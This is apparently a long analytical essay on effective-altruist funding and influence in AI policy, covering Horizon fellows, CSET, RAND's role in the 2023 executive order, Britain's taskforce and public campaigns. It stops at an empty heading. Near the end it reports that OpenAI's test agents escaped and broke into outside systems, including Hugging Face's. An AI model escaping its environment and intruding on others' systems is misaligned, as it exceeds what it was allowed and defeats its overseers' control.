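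Sam Bankman-Fried is the obvious counterexample, since he committed an enormous fraud while promising to give his fortune away. Brennan answers that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud and that 80,000 Hours had consistently advised against taking harmful jobs. But condemning the fraud afterwards doesn't show whether the reasoning helped him commit it. He also may not have believed that reasoning. According to The New Republic, he all but admitted to a journalist after FTX collapsed that his altruism was a way of making the scramble for wealth and power look noble. If so, his case is evidence that the doctrine is useful to frauds, but it reveals little about what the doctrine leads sincere people to do.

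In *Time* magazine in 2023, Yudkowsky proposed an international agreement to halt the largest AI training runs, enforced if necessary by airstrikes on rogue data centres, even at some risk of nuclear war. Crary treats this as the extreme of the doomer position. Brennan replies that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that the moratorium Torres favours would presumably need some threat of force as well. Yudkowsky argued for the policy publicly and wanted governments to carry it out under a treaty, which is about as much consent as international politics usually provides. People living near a data centre in a country that refused to sign would have no say, but the same is true of every treaty that its members enforce on outsiders.

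## Funded staff and advisers in government

Yudkowsky argued for his treaty in a magazine, where anyone could read it and object. Others in the AI-safety movement have worked much closer to officials, and critics have their best evidence about this work because grants and job placements leave records. In October 2023 Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that the foundation then called Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a little-known nonprofit.

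Hardly anyone disputes that, but people disagree about whether the fellows changed any policy and whether the arrangement was unusual in Washington, where AI companies also help pay for congressional staff.

### From a grant to a desk in the Senate

Open Philanthropy effectively created the nonprofit Horizon Institute for Public Service in 2022 and set aside nearly $3 million for what became its first group of fellows. Horizon's founders began as consultants to the foundation, then set up their own legal entity that could pay the fellows directly.

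One of Horizon's founders described its fellowship in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* Fellows start with about ten weeks of part-time, mostly online training in how policymaking works and how to write for policymakers. They then talk to possible hosts until they agree on a match. Horizon pays the fellow to work for the host, which may be a think tank or part of the government. The legal basis is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets outside institutions lend people to the government.

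By the autumn of 2023, Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for all three senators whom Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on to lead on AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed a licensing regime for advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State and for two congressional committees with a large say over AI rules. According to an Open Philanthropy web page, fellows would be involved in "drafting legislation". At least two attended a Senate forum on AI in September 2023 that was closed to the press.

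Horizon's fellowship programme has grown since, and by November 2025 it had more than 85 fellows and alumni. That month, the Washington Examiner's investigation *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Horizon had also placed people in the White House, the Commerce Department and the conservative Heritage Foundation. In 2026 it added a senior level for people with 12 or more years' experience, who may advise senior decision-makers, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). It also runs an AI Rapid Response Fellowship for experienced people who want to start sooner.

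Fellowships often lead to careers in government. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a sympathetic assessment for donors, found that every fellow who had finished by then had stayed in policy or public service. The Senate Commerce Committee, for example, hired its fellow full-time.

The sums have grown too. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile based on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Moskovitz and Tuna gave 39% of this, $11.8 million, through Good Ventures in 2023. Another $14 million, about 46%, came through the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which can pass on donors' money without naming them. The filings therefore don't show who originally gave that money, and the couple's share could be higher than 39%.

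### Independence and disclosure

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows shouldn't work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests, let alone draft laws about them. David Skaggs, a former congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked people to imagine AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby, paying for foreign-policy staff on Capitol Hill through a supposedly independent foundation.

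Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's executive director, replied that the programme doesn't pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks or steer fellows to particular offices. He said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but he didn't answer when Politico asked how much of its money still came from there. Mike Levine, a spokesman for the foundation, said it had played no active role in choosing, training or placing fellows, even at the start. He wouldn't say how much it had spent on them in total. Horizon says it takes no government or corporate money, according to fundsforNGOs.

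The denial about screening is probably true but less reassuring than it sounds. In a document last updated in August 2022, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and didn't expect any particular worldview. The sentence about shared interests later disappeared from Horizon's website. The fellowship could end up with few sceptics without rejecting any if its advertisement mostly attracted believers, who would have heard about it first through the movement's own forums and job boards.

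A source close to Horizon, however, told the Washington Examiner that the fellows hold a wide range of views on effective altruism and export controls, and some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. The newspaper reported this in a mostly hostile investigation, which makes it somewhat more credible.

In the imaginary case of an official on a foundation's salary, much depended on who chose the official and whether the ministry could replace the money. Horizon does fairly well on the first point because the offices pick their own fellows, but worse on the second because most congressional offices can't afford to replace the funding. An office that loses its fellow may therefore lose its only expert on AI. However, the office depends on outside money rather than on Horizon specifically, and other programmes could provide some of it.

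Disclosure was good enough for a determined reporter but poor for almost everyone else. Horizon listed its fellows' names and past jobs on its website, and Open Philanthropy published its grants. But a civil-rights lawyer meeting a senator's AI adviser would have had to look up both to learn who paid the adviser. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, complained to Politico that "it's all kind of hidden".

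### What the fellows changed

The most concrete suggestions of influence concern export controls, which limit the advanced chips that American companies may sell to China. Many effective altruists support these controls. According to Horizon's profiles, one fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both got offers to stay in government.

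Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, also hosted a Horizon fellow. In August 2025 he introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. The Senate included it in its version of the annual defence bill. His office didn't reply when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the act.

This is weak evidence that the fellow caused the bill. Plenty of people want to keep chips from China for military reasons that have nothing to do with human extinction, and Banks had also worked on letters with the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren about the chipmaker Nvidia's dealings there. A senator who already worries about chips is also likely to pick a fellow who knows about them. To find out whether fellows influence legislation, somebody would have to compare offices that hosted a fellow with similar offices that wanted one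 and didn't get one, and nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

Licensing is a better test because it was much closer to the movement's particular concerns. Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley proposed licences for advanced AI in 2023, and several experts at think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy were arguing for them. Blumenthal's spokesperson wouldn't say whether the fellow in his office was working on the plan, and said only that the senator makes his own decisions. The fellows may have made the idea more respectable, but Congress had not passed a licensing law when its term ended in January 2025, even though the network had people in nearly all the right offices.

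The other offices described fairly ordinary jobs. They said Senator Martin Heinrich's fellow worked under senior aides, Senator Todd Young's fellow focused on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked largely on a semiconductor law. The offices would have said this whether or not it were true, but their accounts match how congressional offices normally treat people on one-year contracts.

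### Other people's fellows

For decades, Congress has used outsiders' money to pay for expertise. It closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, and staff budgets have tightened since. Travis Moore, a former House aide, told the reporter Brendan Bordelon that about ten years earlier he had to write his boss's position on a cybersecurity bill, found nobody in Congress who could answer his questions, and ended up asking a big technology company. This made him "deeply uncomfortable", so he founded TechCongress, which pays technologists to spend a year in congressional offices. TechCongress began with money from Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, but later gave up corporate funding in favour of philanthropies such as the Knight and Ford Foundations.

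AI companies pay for fellows more directly. Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a respected science nonprofit, placed six AI fellows in Senate offices in autumn 2023. Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money, roughly enough to fund two of the six. Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising both Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed the idea to the AAAS chief executive over dinner in July and then wrote to friends who ran the companies. He said he acted on his own initiative. AAAS said the companies had no say in who was chosen or where they were placed.

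Two of the six went to Heinrich and Senator Mike Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. Horizon gave the AAAS programme $150,000, so the AI companies and the movement's main philanthropic funder were helping to pay for the same staff. Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* also lists a $240,000 grant from Horizon to TechCongress. The comparison programmes are therefore not completely separate from Horizon.

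| Programme | People placed | Who pays | Money from AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 15 in congressional offices by November 2025, and more in agencies and think tanks | Good Ventures, donor-advised funds and others | None, by its own account |
| AAAS AI fellows | 6 in Senate offices in 2023 | Companies, foundations, nonprofits and individuals | About 35% |
| TechCongress | 140 in congressional offices by February 2026 | Mostly philanthropies | None in recent years |

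The Examiner counted 15 Horizon fellows in congressional offices, and Roll Call's *Trading startups for statutes* (2026) gives the TechCongress total as 140, or about nine for every Horizon fellow. But TechCongress is in its eleventh year, and Horizon had been placing people for only about three. Per year, the figures are roughly 13 for TechCongress and 5 for Horizon, or about two and a half to one.

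The ratio leaves out a great deal:

- Most Horizon fellows never worked in Congress, and some of those in agencies may have had more influence on AI rules.
- TechCongress fellows cover every kind of technology. One of them, Victoria Houed, worked on rural broadband and an antitrust report. If you counted only people who work on AI, Horizon's share would be larger.
- A count treats every desk as equal. Houed learned on the Hill that power depends on leadership posts, committees and seniority more than on good ideas, and in 2023 Horizon had fellows with all three of Schumer's lieutenants.

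Horizon is a modest part of the large system of sponsored staff, but it is more important among the few who work on AI. Its critics are right that its placements were strategic in effect, although Horizon says fellows and hosts choose them.

AI companies also gain access to congressional aides through paid trips. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes how the Innovative Future Collective, a group full of lobbyists for firms such as OpenAI and the investor Andreessen Horowitz, paid for senior aides to visit technology companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles, New York and London. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reports that another industry nonprofit flew a dozen aides to Austin to meet companies including Google and Nvidia, which wanted Congress to override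 state AI laws. Such trips can presumably make aides more sympathetic to the companies.

A trip lasts a few days, while a fellow stays for a year and may help to write the bill, so the fellowship looks like the stronger form of influence if judged only by time. But the fellow answers to the senator, while the lobbyist on the trip answers to the company. Neither trips nor fellowships would normally appear in the lobbying totals that companies report, so those totals are a poor guide to who has the most access. The industry can also spend far more on elections. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party's AI Plan* reports that Leading the Future, a pro-industry political fund, has $100 million, over three times the total of all the grants to Horizon that Grantable lists.

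Stretton was consistent in calling both the AAAS and Horizon fellowships conflicts of interest. Anyone who condemns one programme and defends the other needs a reason other than which side funds each. One possible reason is that Microsoft profits from weak rules and Moskovitz doesn't, though he did invest in Anthropic in 2021. He promised to put any returns into philanthropy, and in 2025 he transferred the stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity.

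### From Georgetown to the White House

Open Philanthropy spent much more on think tanks than on fellows. It gave Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) $55 million before the center launched in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. This was nearly all of CSET's funding at the time. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was a prominent figure in effective altruism. He joined the Biden White House in March 2021, left in 2022, and became head of the RAND Corporation, an old and influential think tank.

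The government files behind the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) show that Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act to hire Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, to help with the administration's AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed it monthly.

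Taxpayers, not Moskovitz, paid for his time in the White House. The foundation had funded his previous workplace, which probably made it easier for Matheny to find him. That is a real advantage, but most experts enter government this way, including those from think tanks favoured by the oil industry.

Buchanan became one of the main architects of the limits on selling advanced chips to China. The newspaper stresses that Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged the Trump administration to keep them. But Anthropic made that request in a 2025 letter, more than two years after the first controls on AI chips. The letter shows that the company liked the policy, but it is weak evidence of why Buchanan wanted it. He says that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff, and that Trump has hired AI experts under the same law. The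 newspaper concedes that donors often choose people who already agree with them.

CSET says it keeps complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasise harms AI is already causing. There is no evidence that the foundation dictated any of its conclusions. But a funder giving $97 million can shape a centre's work without doing so, by choosing a director whose judgement it trusts and letting the director hire.

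### RAND and the 2023 executive order

RAND is the strongest case, because its staff's role in a particular policy is documented. Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May to study biosecurity, to be spent as Matheny saw fit. On 19 April Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked in the Biden White House, emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to people at another network of policy groups. He said that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". A RAND spokesman said Alstott made this request because the document wasn't final.

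On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order on AI. Its fourth section directed the government's standards body to work on AI safety and required companies to tell the government when they were training very powerful models and how the models did in safety tests. Shortly before, Matheny had told a RAND meeting that the think tank's analyses had "informed" a key executive action due the following week. In December Politico reported that Alstott and colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for the fourth section.

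RAND described a narrower role. Its spokesman said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and a spokesperson told Fox News that Matheny himself had "no role" in writing the order. An AI researcher, in a Politico quote repeated by Liberty Nation, replied that this was an "influence operation" because RAND had recommended the key provisions in the first place, rather than merely helping with the administration's own priorities. RAND was leading the White House if the plan for reporting rules came from RAND, but was only providing expertise if the White House already wanted such rules and asked RAND to word them.

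In a September 2024 letter on the website of the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz pointed out that the order contained all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate panel in September 2023. The letter is partisan, and much of it is about a supposed plan to censor conservatives. The overlap is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Alstott testified about six weeks before the order came out, when RAND was probably already advising on it. He may have been recommending in public what he was already working on in private.

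Judged by Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving capture, with the public interest taken to mean that officials weigh all the serious views, the case goes like this:

- **Cause.** This is fairly strong. RAND's staff wrote drafts, and the order included what they recommended. On the other side, the White House had already persuaded leading AI companies to promise safety tests in July 2023, so it might well have adopted some reporting rule without RAND.
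- **Intent.** Alstott clearly meant to influence policy, as any policy researcher does. The nearest thing to evidence that he wanted to avoid debate is his request for secrecy, and that concerned a plan for Congress which 40 staff of both parties had seen.
- **Shift.** The charge fails here, because the same order also dealt with civil rights and job losses. To show capture, a critic would need to find somebody with a serious objection to the fourth section whom the White House refused to hear.

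It is much easier to show that RAND's part in the order was badly disclosed. The public learned of it about six weeks after the order came out, from press reports based partly on a recording from inside RAND. Opponents of the reporting rules could have criticised them in November, but they didn't know who had drafted the rules or which foundation had been funding the drafters' research.

### Repeated messages and the fear of losing money

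Some critics think the grants affected the policy debate more than any one policy. In *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (Schreckinger, 2023), Bordelon said that Open Philanthropy's money usually comes with few conditions beyond the area to work on, but he thought it had still had a "chilling effect". He said that policy experts who found the focus on extinction excessive were reluctant to say so on the record, and that think tanks were "all saying the same thing". In his view, the money had left out the idea that AI will be like any other technology, with setbacks that people muddle through.

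This is the kind of evidence that critics who blame funding for narrowing debate ought to provide, but it is hard to check because the people said to be afraid won't give their names. Some evidence points the other way. Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, wrote in Barron's that the quarrel between effective altruists and people who want AI sooner was a distraction for AI policy. He told VentureBeat that RAND was not set up for anyone to push an ideological agenda. So at least one person publicly criticised the movement's ideas from inside an institution that had a lot of the movement's money. But Posard was a military sociologist, and an AI researcher whose next contract depended on the foundation might have been more careful.

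The harshest critics in Politico's articles, such as Venkatasubramanian and the Berkeley researcher Deborah Raji, were academics. Raji said the civil-rights groups trying to offer Congress another view were outgunned by a much better organised and more uniform network. Levine replied that the foundation also supports many people who don't particularly share its concerns about catastrophe. These statements could both be true, because a funder so much larger than the others can support some dissenters and still determine what most of the field works on.

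Officials also had their own sources of information. Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Pentagon whose company takes no philanthropic money, told VentureBeat that the department had been working on AI long before effective altruists "stumbled into" Washington, and that officials were not being duped. A former official could be expected to say so, but the Pentagon did have its own AI centre and policy on responsible AI.

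### Britain's taskforce and summit

The British government changed its mind faster than the American one. Its March 2023 white paper on AI described existential risk only as "high impact, low probability". Within six months, Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, had set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, spoken publicly of existential risk and announced an international safety summit for November.

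The taskforce drew heavily on the movement. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, was a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic who had written a widely read article in April warning of "God-like AI". Three of its first four new partner organisations had received money from effective altruist donors. They included the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy, and the auditing project that grew out of Christiano's research nonprofit. David Krueger, one of the two researchers who joined, had received a $1 million grant from Open Philanthropy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience arranged to lend the government its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, for one day a week in the run-up to the summit. In July it also presented the prime minister's advisers with a paper on regulating the most powerful models, which discussed licensing.

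Hogarth's taskforce used public money, so the British case is about whom ministers asked for advice more than about salaries. Matt Clifford, who was helping to prepare the summit, told an effective altruism conference in June that people who cared about AI safety should consider joining the government or going on secondment. Luke Kemp, Cremer's co-author, was uneasy about such secondments. He thought researchers with deep ties to the AI companies couldn't expect people to trust them as fair regulators. Whittlestone said she shared the worry about the companies and had been pressing for more independent experts at the summit.

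The timing is the best evidence that the network had an effect, but it is also the weakest part of the argument, because ChatGPT had just become famous and Hinton and other scientists were warning about AI in the same few months. Belfield, an effective altruist, said that groups like his had been petitioning ministers for years and that he wasn't sure they had got any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he added. ChatGPT's fame and the scientists' warnings probably made ministers want advice, and the network's earlier work made it the obvious place to get it. If so, donors' money didn't cause the change of policy, but it had paid for most of the people who were ready when it came.

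Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed the summit's declaration on the risks of AI. This is only slight evidence that they had reached the same view independently, because the hosts chose the subject. The host government denied that its AI policy was narrow, but it had decided that the summit would be about the most advanced models, and researchers who study bias or privacy had reason to feel that somebody else had set the agenda.

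### The reversals of 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration later rescinded the chip-export rule that Anthropic had asked it to keep. Biden's government had founded the US AI Safety Institute after the order, and in June the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Forlini reports that by September 2026 senior Pentagon officials were attacking effective altruism by name.

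These reversals are good evidence against lasting capture of the American executive. If the movement had made its worldview the government's default, removing it should have taken more than one election. The 2023 order was also reversible, and people who thought Biden had listened to the wrong people used an election to reverse it.

The changes made in 2025 are much weaker evidence about what happened before then. An incoming president can clear out an office whether or not somebody had captured it. The changes also don't show that the new administration weighs rival views better, since Sacks, one of its main AI advisers, had strong opinions of his own and friends in the industry. The Commerce Department's institute kept its job of testing powerful models under its new name. That could mean that the movement's habits had stuck, or that any government would want to know what the models can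 do.

Britain also renamed its institute in 2025, replacing "Safety" with "Security". With the change, it dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work and kept dangerous weapons and cyberattacks. This moved the institute closer to the movement's priorities, so one can infer little from a change of name alone.

The people and programmes have lasted better than the policies. By November 2025, Horizon was placing fellows in more Republican offices than Democratic ones. According to Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*, most of Biden's senior AI staff went to universities and think tanks, and some to AI companies, so a future president who wants their advice can easily find them.

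## Campaigns to win public support, and what the public thinks

The AI-safety movement tries to persuade voters as well as officials, and critics say it has manufactured the public's alarm about AI. In Fortune's (2025) summary, David Sacks thinks Americans distrust AI because of a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires, not because AI threatens their jobs or privacy.

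Evidence about a campaign's methods can't show what effect it had, because honest and dishonest campaigns alike can persuade many people or nobody. The methods are easier to examine than the effect.

### Slogans, signatures and template emails

Campaigners of all kinds test their messages, much as Bernays recommended in 1947. They write several versions of an argument, show each to a randomly chosen group, and then ask every group the same question. Suppose 48% of people support a law after reading about human extinction, and 55% do after reading about chatbots that harm children. The campaigner will probably talk about children.

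Campaigners can test messages and still tell the truth, as long as they believe every version. The problem is what the winning version leaves out. A parent who supports a law to protect children hasn't agreed to a licensing regime for the largest AI models, and may be annoyed to learn that the campaigner wanted one all along. But plenty of people worry about both children's safety and the largest models, and a politician who talks about jobs in one town and hospitals in another isn't lying to either. A fair standard might be that campaigners should be happy for each audience to hear what they tell the others.

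Encode, an advocacy group that has worked on AI laws in California, does fairly well by this standard. It describes itself on its website as a "small advocacy team" that builds coalitions and influences leaders. It lists bioweapons, harm to children, loss of liberties and AI escaping human control together, so readers who come out of concern for children will also see the concern about AI escaping control.

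Open letters are even more transparent, because people sign them by name and anyone can reply. The Future of Life Institute organised the largest recent one in 2025, and more than 50,000 people had signed it when the Center for AI Safety covered it in its newsletter. The signatories want a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it, and few other campaigns make public consent an explicit condition.

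The number of signatures is much less informative than the names. Even if all 50,000 signatories were American, they would be about one adult in five thousand, and they were self-selected. Supporters of the July 2026 letter also shared a ready-made email to send to members of Congress, expecting an aide to add each one to a tally. The tactic is standard, and the senders presumably mean what they send, but an aide who counts the emails learns more about the reach of the organisers' mailing list than about opinion in the district.

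### Paying for reporters and religious projects

Some donors pay the salaries of journalists who cover AI. The Fox News report *Top media outlets fail to disclose who is bankrolling their AI reporters* (Briceno, August 2026) said that outlets including TIME and The Verge were employing fellows without telling readers that a nonprofit backed by an Anthropic investor paid them. The Washington Examiner had published a similar investigation in November 2025.

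If Briceno is right, the arrangement was not properly disclosed, which an editor could fix by adding one sentence. The Verge has published such a disclosure about the content deal that its parent company signed with OpenAI in 2024. TIME also signed a content deal with OpenAI that year. Readers of these outlets have therefore had reason to wonder about money from both sides of the debate.

It is harder to predict which way the fellowships would bias coverage. A donor who holds shares in Anthropic and fears AI might like flattering stories about Anthropic, frightening stories about AI, or both. There is no evidence that donors dictated any article, and the fellows' editors remain responsible for what they publish. The fellowships probably have more effect on how much AI coverage there is. A newsroom that is short of money will take a free AI reporter, and if nobody offers it a free housing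 reporter, its readers will get more stories about AI and fewer about housing. This fits Herman and Chomsky's third filter, and it can happen even if every story is accurate.

The Future of Life Institute has also offered grants of $30,000 to $300,000 for religious projects about "the challenges posed by the AGI race". *The Missionaries of AI Doom*, published by The Dossier, a hostile newsletter, gives the fullest account. It reports that the institute has funded a Buddhist initiative on AI, a Nigerian religious coalition and a Muslim–Christian one. The institute also paid for a project that produces teaching materials on AI for pastors and imams. In May 2025 two evangelical ministers, Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, sent President Trump an open letter about AI, which the institute's staff distributed to journalists. Days later Max Tegmark, the institute's president, appeared on a panel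 with Moore at a conference the institute sponsored.

A public call for proposals with published amounts is about as open as grant-making gets. The disclosure problem arises later, if a congregation hears a sermon about AI without knowing that an outside campaign paid for the pastor's materials. The letter raises a milder version of the same problem. Giving a letter to reporters is different from writing it, and Moore and Rodriguez are prominent enough to speak for themselves, but a White House aide who took the letter for spontaneous Christian feeling would have been partly mistaken.

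The Dossier goes further and suggests that faith leaders are promoting an agenda they wouldn't otherwise hold. Some of its evidence is poor. It quotes Gerrit Gong, a leader of the Latter-day Saints, saying "We still need effective altruism" in a speech about AI, and treats this as praise for the movement. He may just have meant that people should help each other effectively. It also cites a request by the National Association of Evangelicals for limits on chatbots, which evangelicals could want for their own reasons.

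Churches were worried about AI before the institute funded any of them. An appendix to the G20 Interfaith Forum's *AI Policy Paper* (2026) lists religious statements on AI, beginning with one from the Southern Baptists' ethics commission in 2019. The Southern Baptist Convention passed a resolution on AI in June 2023, and the World Council of Churches issued a warning the same month. The earliest religious activity that The Dossier attributes to the institute is Tegmark's talk at a Vatican academy in October 2024. The churches' earlier concerns weren't necessarily about extinction, though, and the grants may well have led some churches to focus on it instead.

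### Humans First

Humans First is the closest real example to the imaginary billionaire's parents' group. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that it grew out of a project of the Center for AI Safety, whose early funding came from Open Philanthropy. In March 2026 dozens of New Yorkers met under its name in a church hall. They included Joe Allen, an associate of Trump ally Steve Bannon, and one organiser had become known through the left-wing Sunrise Movement. A month later the group relaunched as "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, a Tea Party veteran who helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. In May more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful AI models before release.

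Jordan Schachtel, who publishes The Dossier, thinks this was the same regulatory programme in a new "wrapper". Kremer answered that Moskovitz hadn't given the Center for AI Safety money for several years, that Humans First had become independent before she joined, and that it had taken nothing from him. She said she got involved because of stories about chatbots manipulating children and helping people commit crimes or suicide. She also said that left and right work too differently to share an organisation.

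Both accounts could be largely true. The founders may have wanted a conservative voice for their cause, and Kremer may hold the views she says she does. Bannon's followers already distrusted technology companies. But "grassroots" describes how a group began, and an organisation that began as a project of a well-funded research nonprofit should be careful about using the word. Kremer has said who doesn't fund the group, but a list of its funders would do much more to answer the charge of astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign organised by a few people as a spontaneous movement.

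The totals that critics cite are of little help here. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" group, told the Examiner that effective altruists had spent $5.9 billion in six years. That is nearly six times Sacks's figure, and it includes left-of-centre political causes and general grant-making, so most of it may have had nothing to do with AI.

### July to September 2026

The most serious allegation of a manufactured campaign covers less than eight weeks in the summer of 2026. Several people had already called for a way to slow AI down. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* describes a mechanism that Anthropic proposed in June for monitoring and enforcing an optional pause. On 9 July, Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on a plan for a "verified slowdown" that the United States and China would agree on.

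On 21 July OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that OpenAI's test agents had escaped and broken into outside systems, including Hugging Face's. OpenAI later stopped some of its work on new models as a result. Two days after the disclosure, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that cited it, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced an amended version of his own AI bill.

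"Pacing the Frontier", the letter from employees of AI companies, appeared on 28 July. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and the blogger Simon Willison later recorded 1,324. The signatories included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival. 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* reports that vice presidents at Meta and Google also signed. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The next day Sam Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

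On 26 August researchers at METR (the auditing organisation that grew out of Christiano's nonprofit) and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, published a 91-page investigation of the incident. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes that the researchers worked from a very large set of records and reached some of their main findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data. The investigation, which embarrassed OpenAI, therefore depended on the company's cooperation.

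On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The thread had well over 100 million views within a day or so, and 27 members of Congress reposted it. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. On 12 September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging the government and the companies to coordinate on limiting the speed of development. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed it within hours.

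### Checking the links

The Stanford Review describes all this as a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. It doesn't allege that anyone arranged the escape of OpenAI's agents, so the effort would have to be a plan, made before 21 July or soon afterwards, that connected the letter, the investigation, the resignation and the essay. The Review cites the biographies of the people involved as evidence of such a plan.

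The Review's account includes five specialist organisations. Guidelight AI Standards and Encode supported the letter, METR and Redwood investigated the incident, and the AI Futures Project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, quickly reposted Coxon's thread. The Review finds that each organisation has some tie to effective altruism. The significance of that finding depends on how often such ties would turn up anyway.

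Suppose that 40% of organisations specialising in AI safety have a tie to effective altruism (EA). This figure is assumed, and the true one may be higher. If you picked five of these organisations at random, the chance that at least one had an EA tie would be about 92% (1 − 0.6^5). An article that reported one tie among five organisations would therefore provide very little evidence of coordination.

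The Review did better than that, finding ties in all five. With the same 40%, this would happen by chance only about 1% of the time (0.4^5). But the result depends heavily on what counts as a tie. The Review includes accounts on an online forum, old jobs, donors, a spouse, and a past relationship between Redwood's founder and an executive of Bankman-Fried's companies. If each person in a ten-person organisation has a one-in-five chance of some connection like these, the organisation will have at least one about 89% of the time, and five such organisations will all have one about 57% of the time.

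The ties are roughly what one would expect in a field that effective altruists did much to build and fund. They support the complaint that a narrow group dominates AI safety, but they are very weak evidence that the group planned the events of the summer, because the same ties would exist if it hadn't.

Some of the Review's particular links are also wrong or misleading:

- It says the letter called on the government to slow AI development. The signatories asked Washington to support work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing down if that ever becomes necessary.
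- It says the investor Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute. He co-founded it, but Tegmark is its president.
- It traces one of Guidelight's leaders, Steven Adler, to effective altruism partly through a stint at the Roots of Progress Institute, which promotes faster technological progress. That would be an odd training ground for someone plotting a slowdown.
- It notes that Lieu and Obernolte had both received donations from Anthropic. But Obernolte's bill was an amended version of an earlier one, and politicians of every kind introduce bills two days after alarming news.

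Adler and Guidelight's other leader, Page Hedley, had also both worked at OpenAI, which is at least as good an explanation of how they came to help organise a letter among employees of AI companies. They did not hide their part, since the Review quotes a statement that the letter had "organizational support" from Guidelight and Encode. The Review prints no reply from any of the people it accuses.

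The earlier calls for a slowdown fit both sides of the argument. People in the movement wanted roughly this policy before the incident and were ready to use it, so that part of the Review's story seems right. But they had also been calling for the policy in public. It is also hard to see Musk, Hassabis or Altman as part of the plot. A board that included people close to effective altruism had tried to remove Altman from OpenAI in 2023.

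### Coxon's resignation

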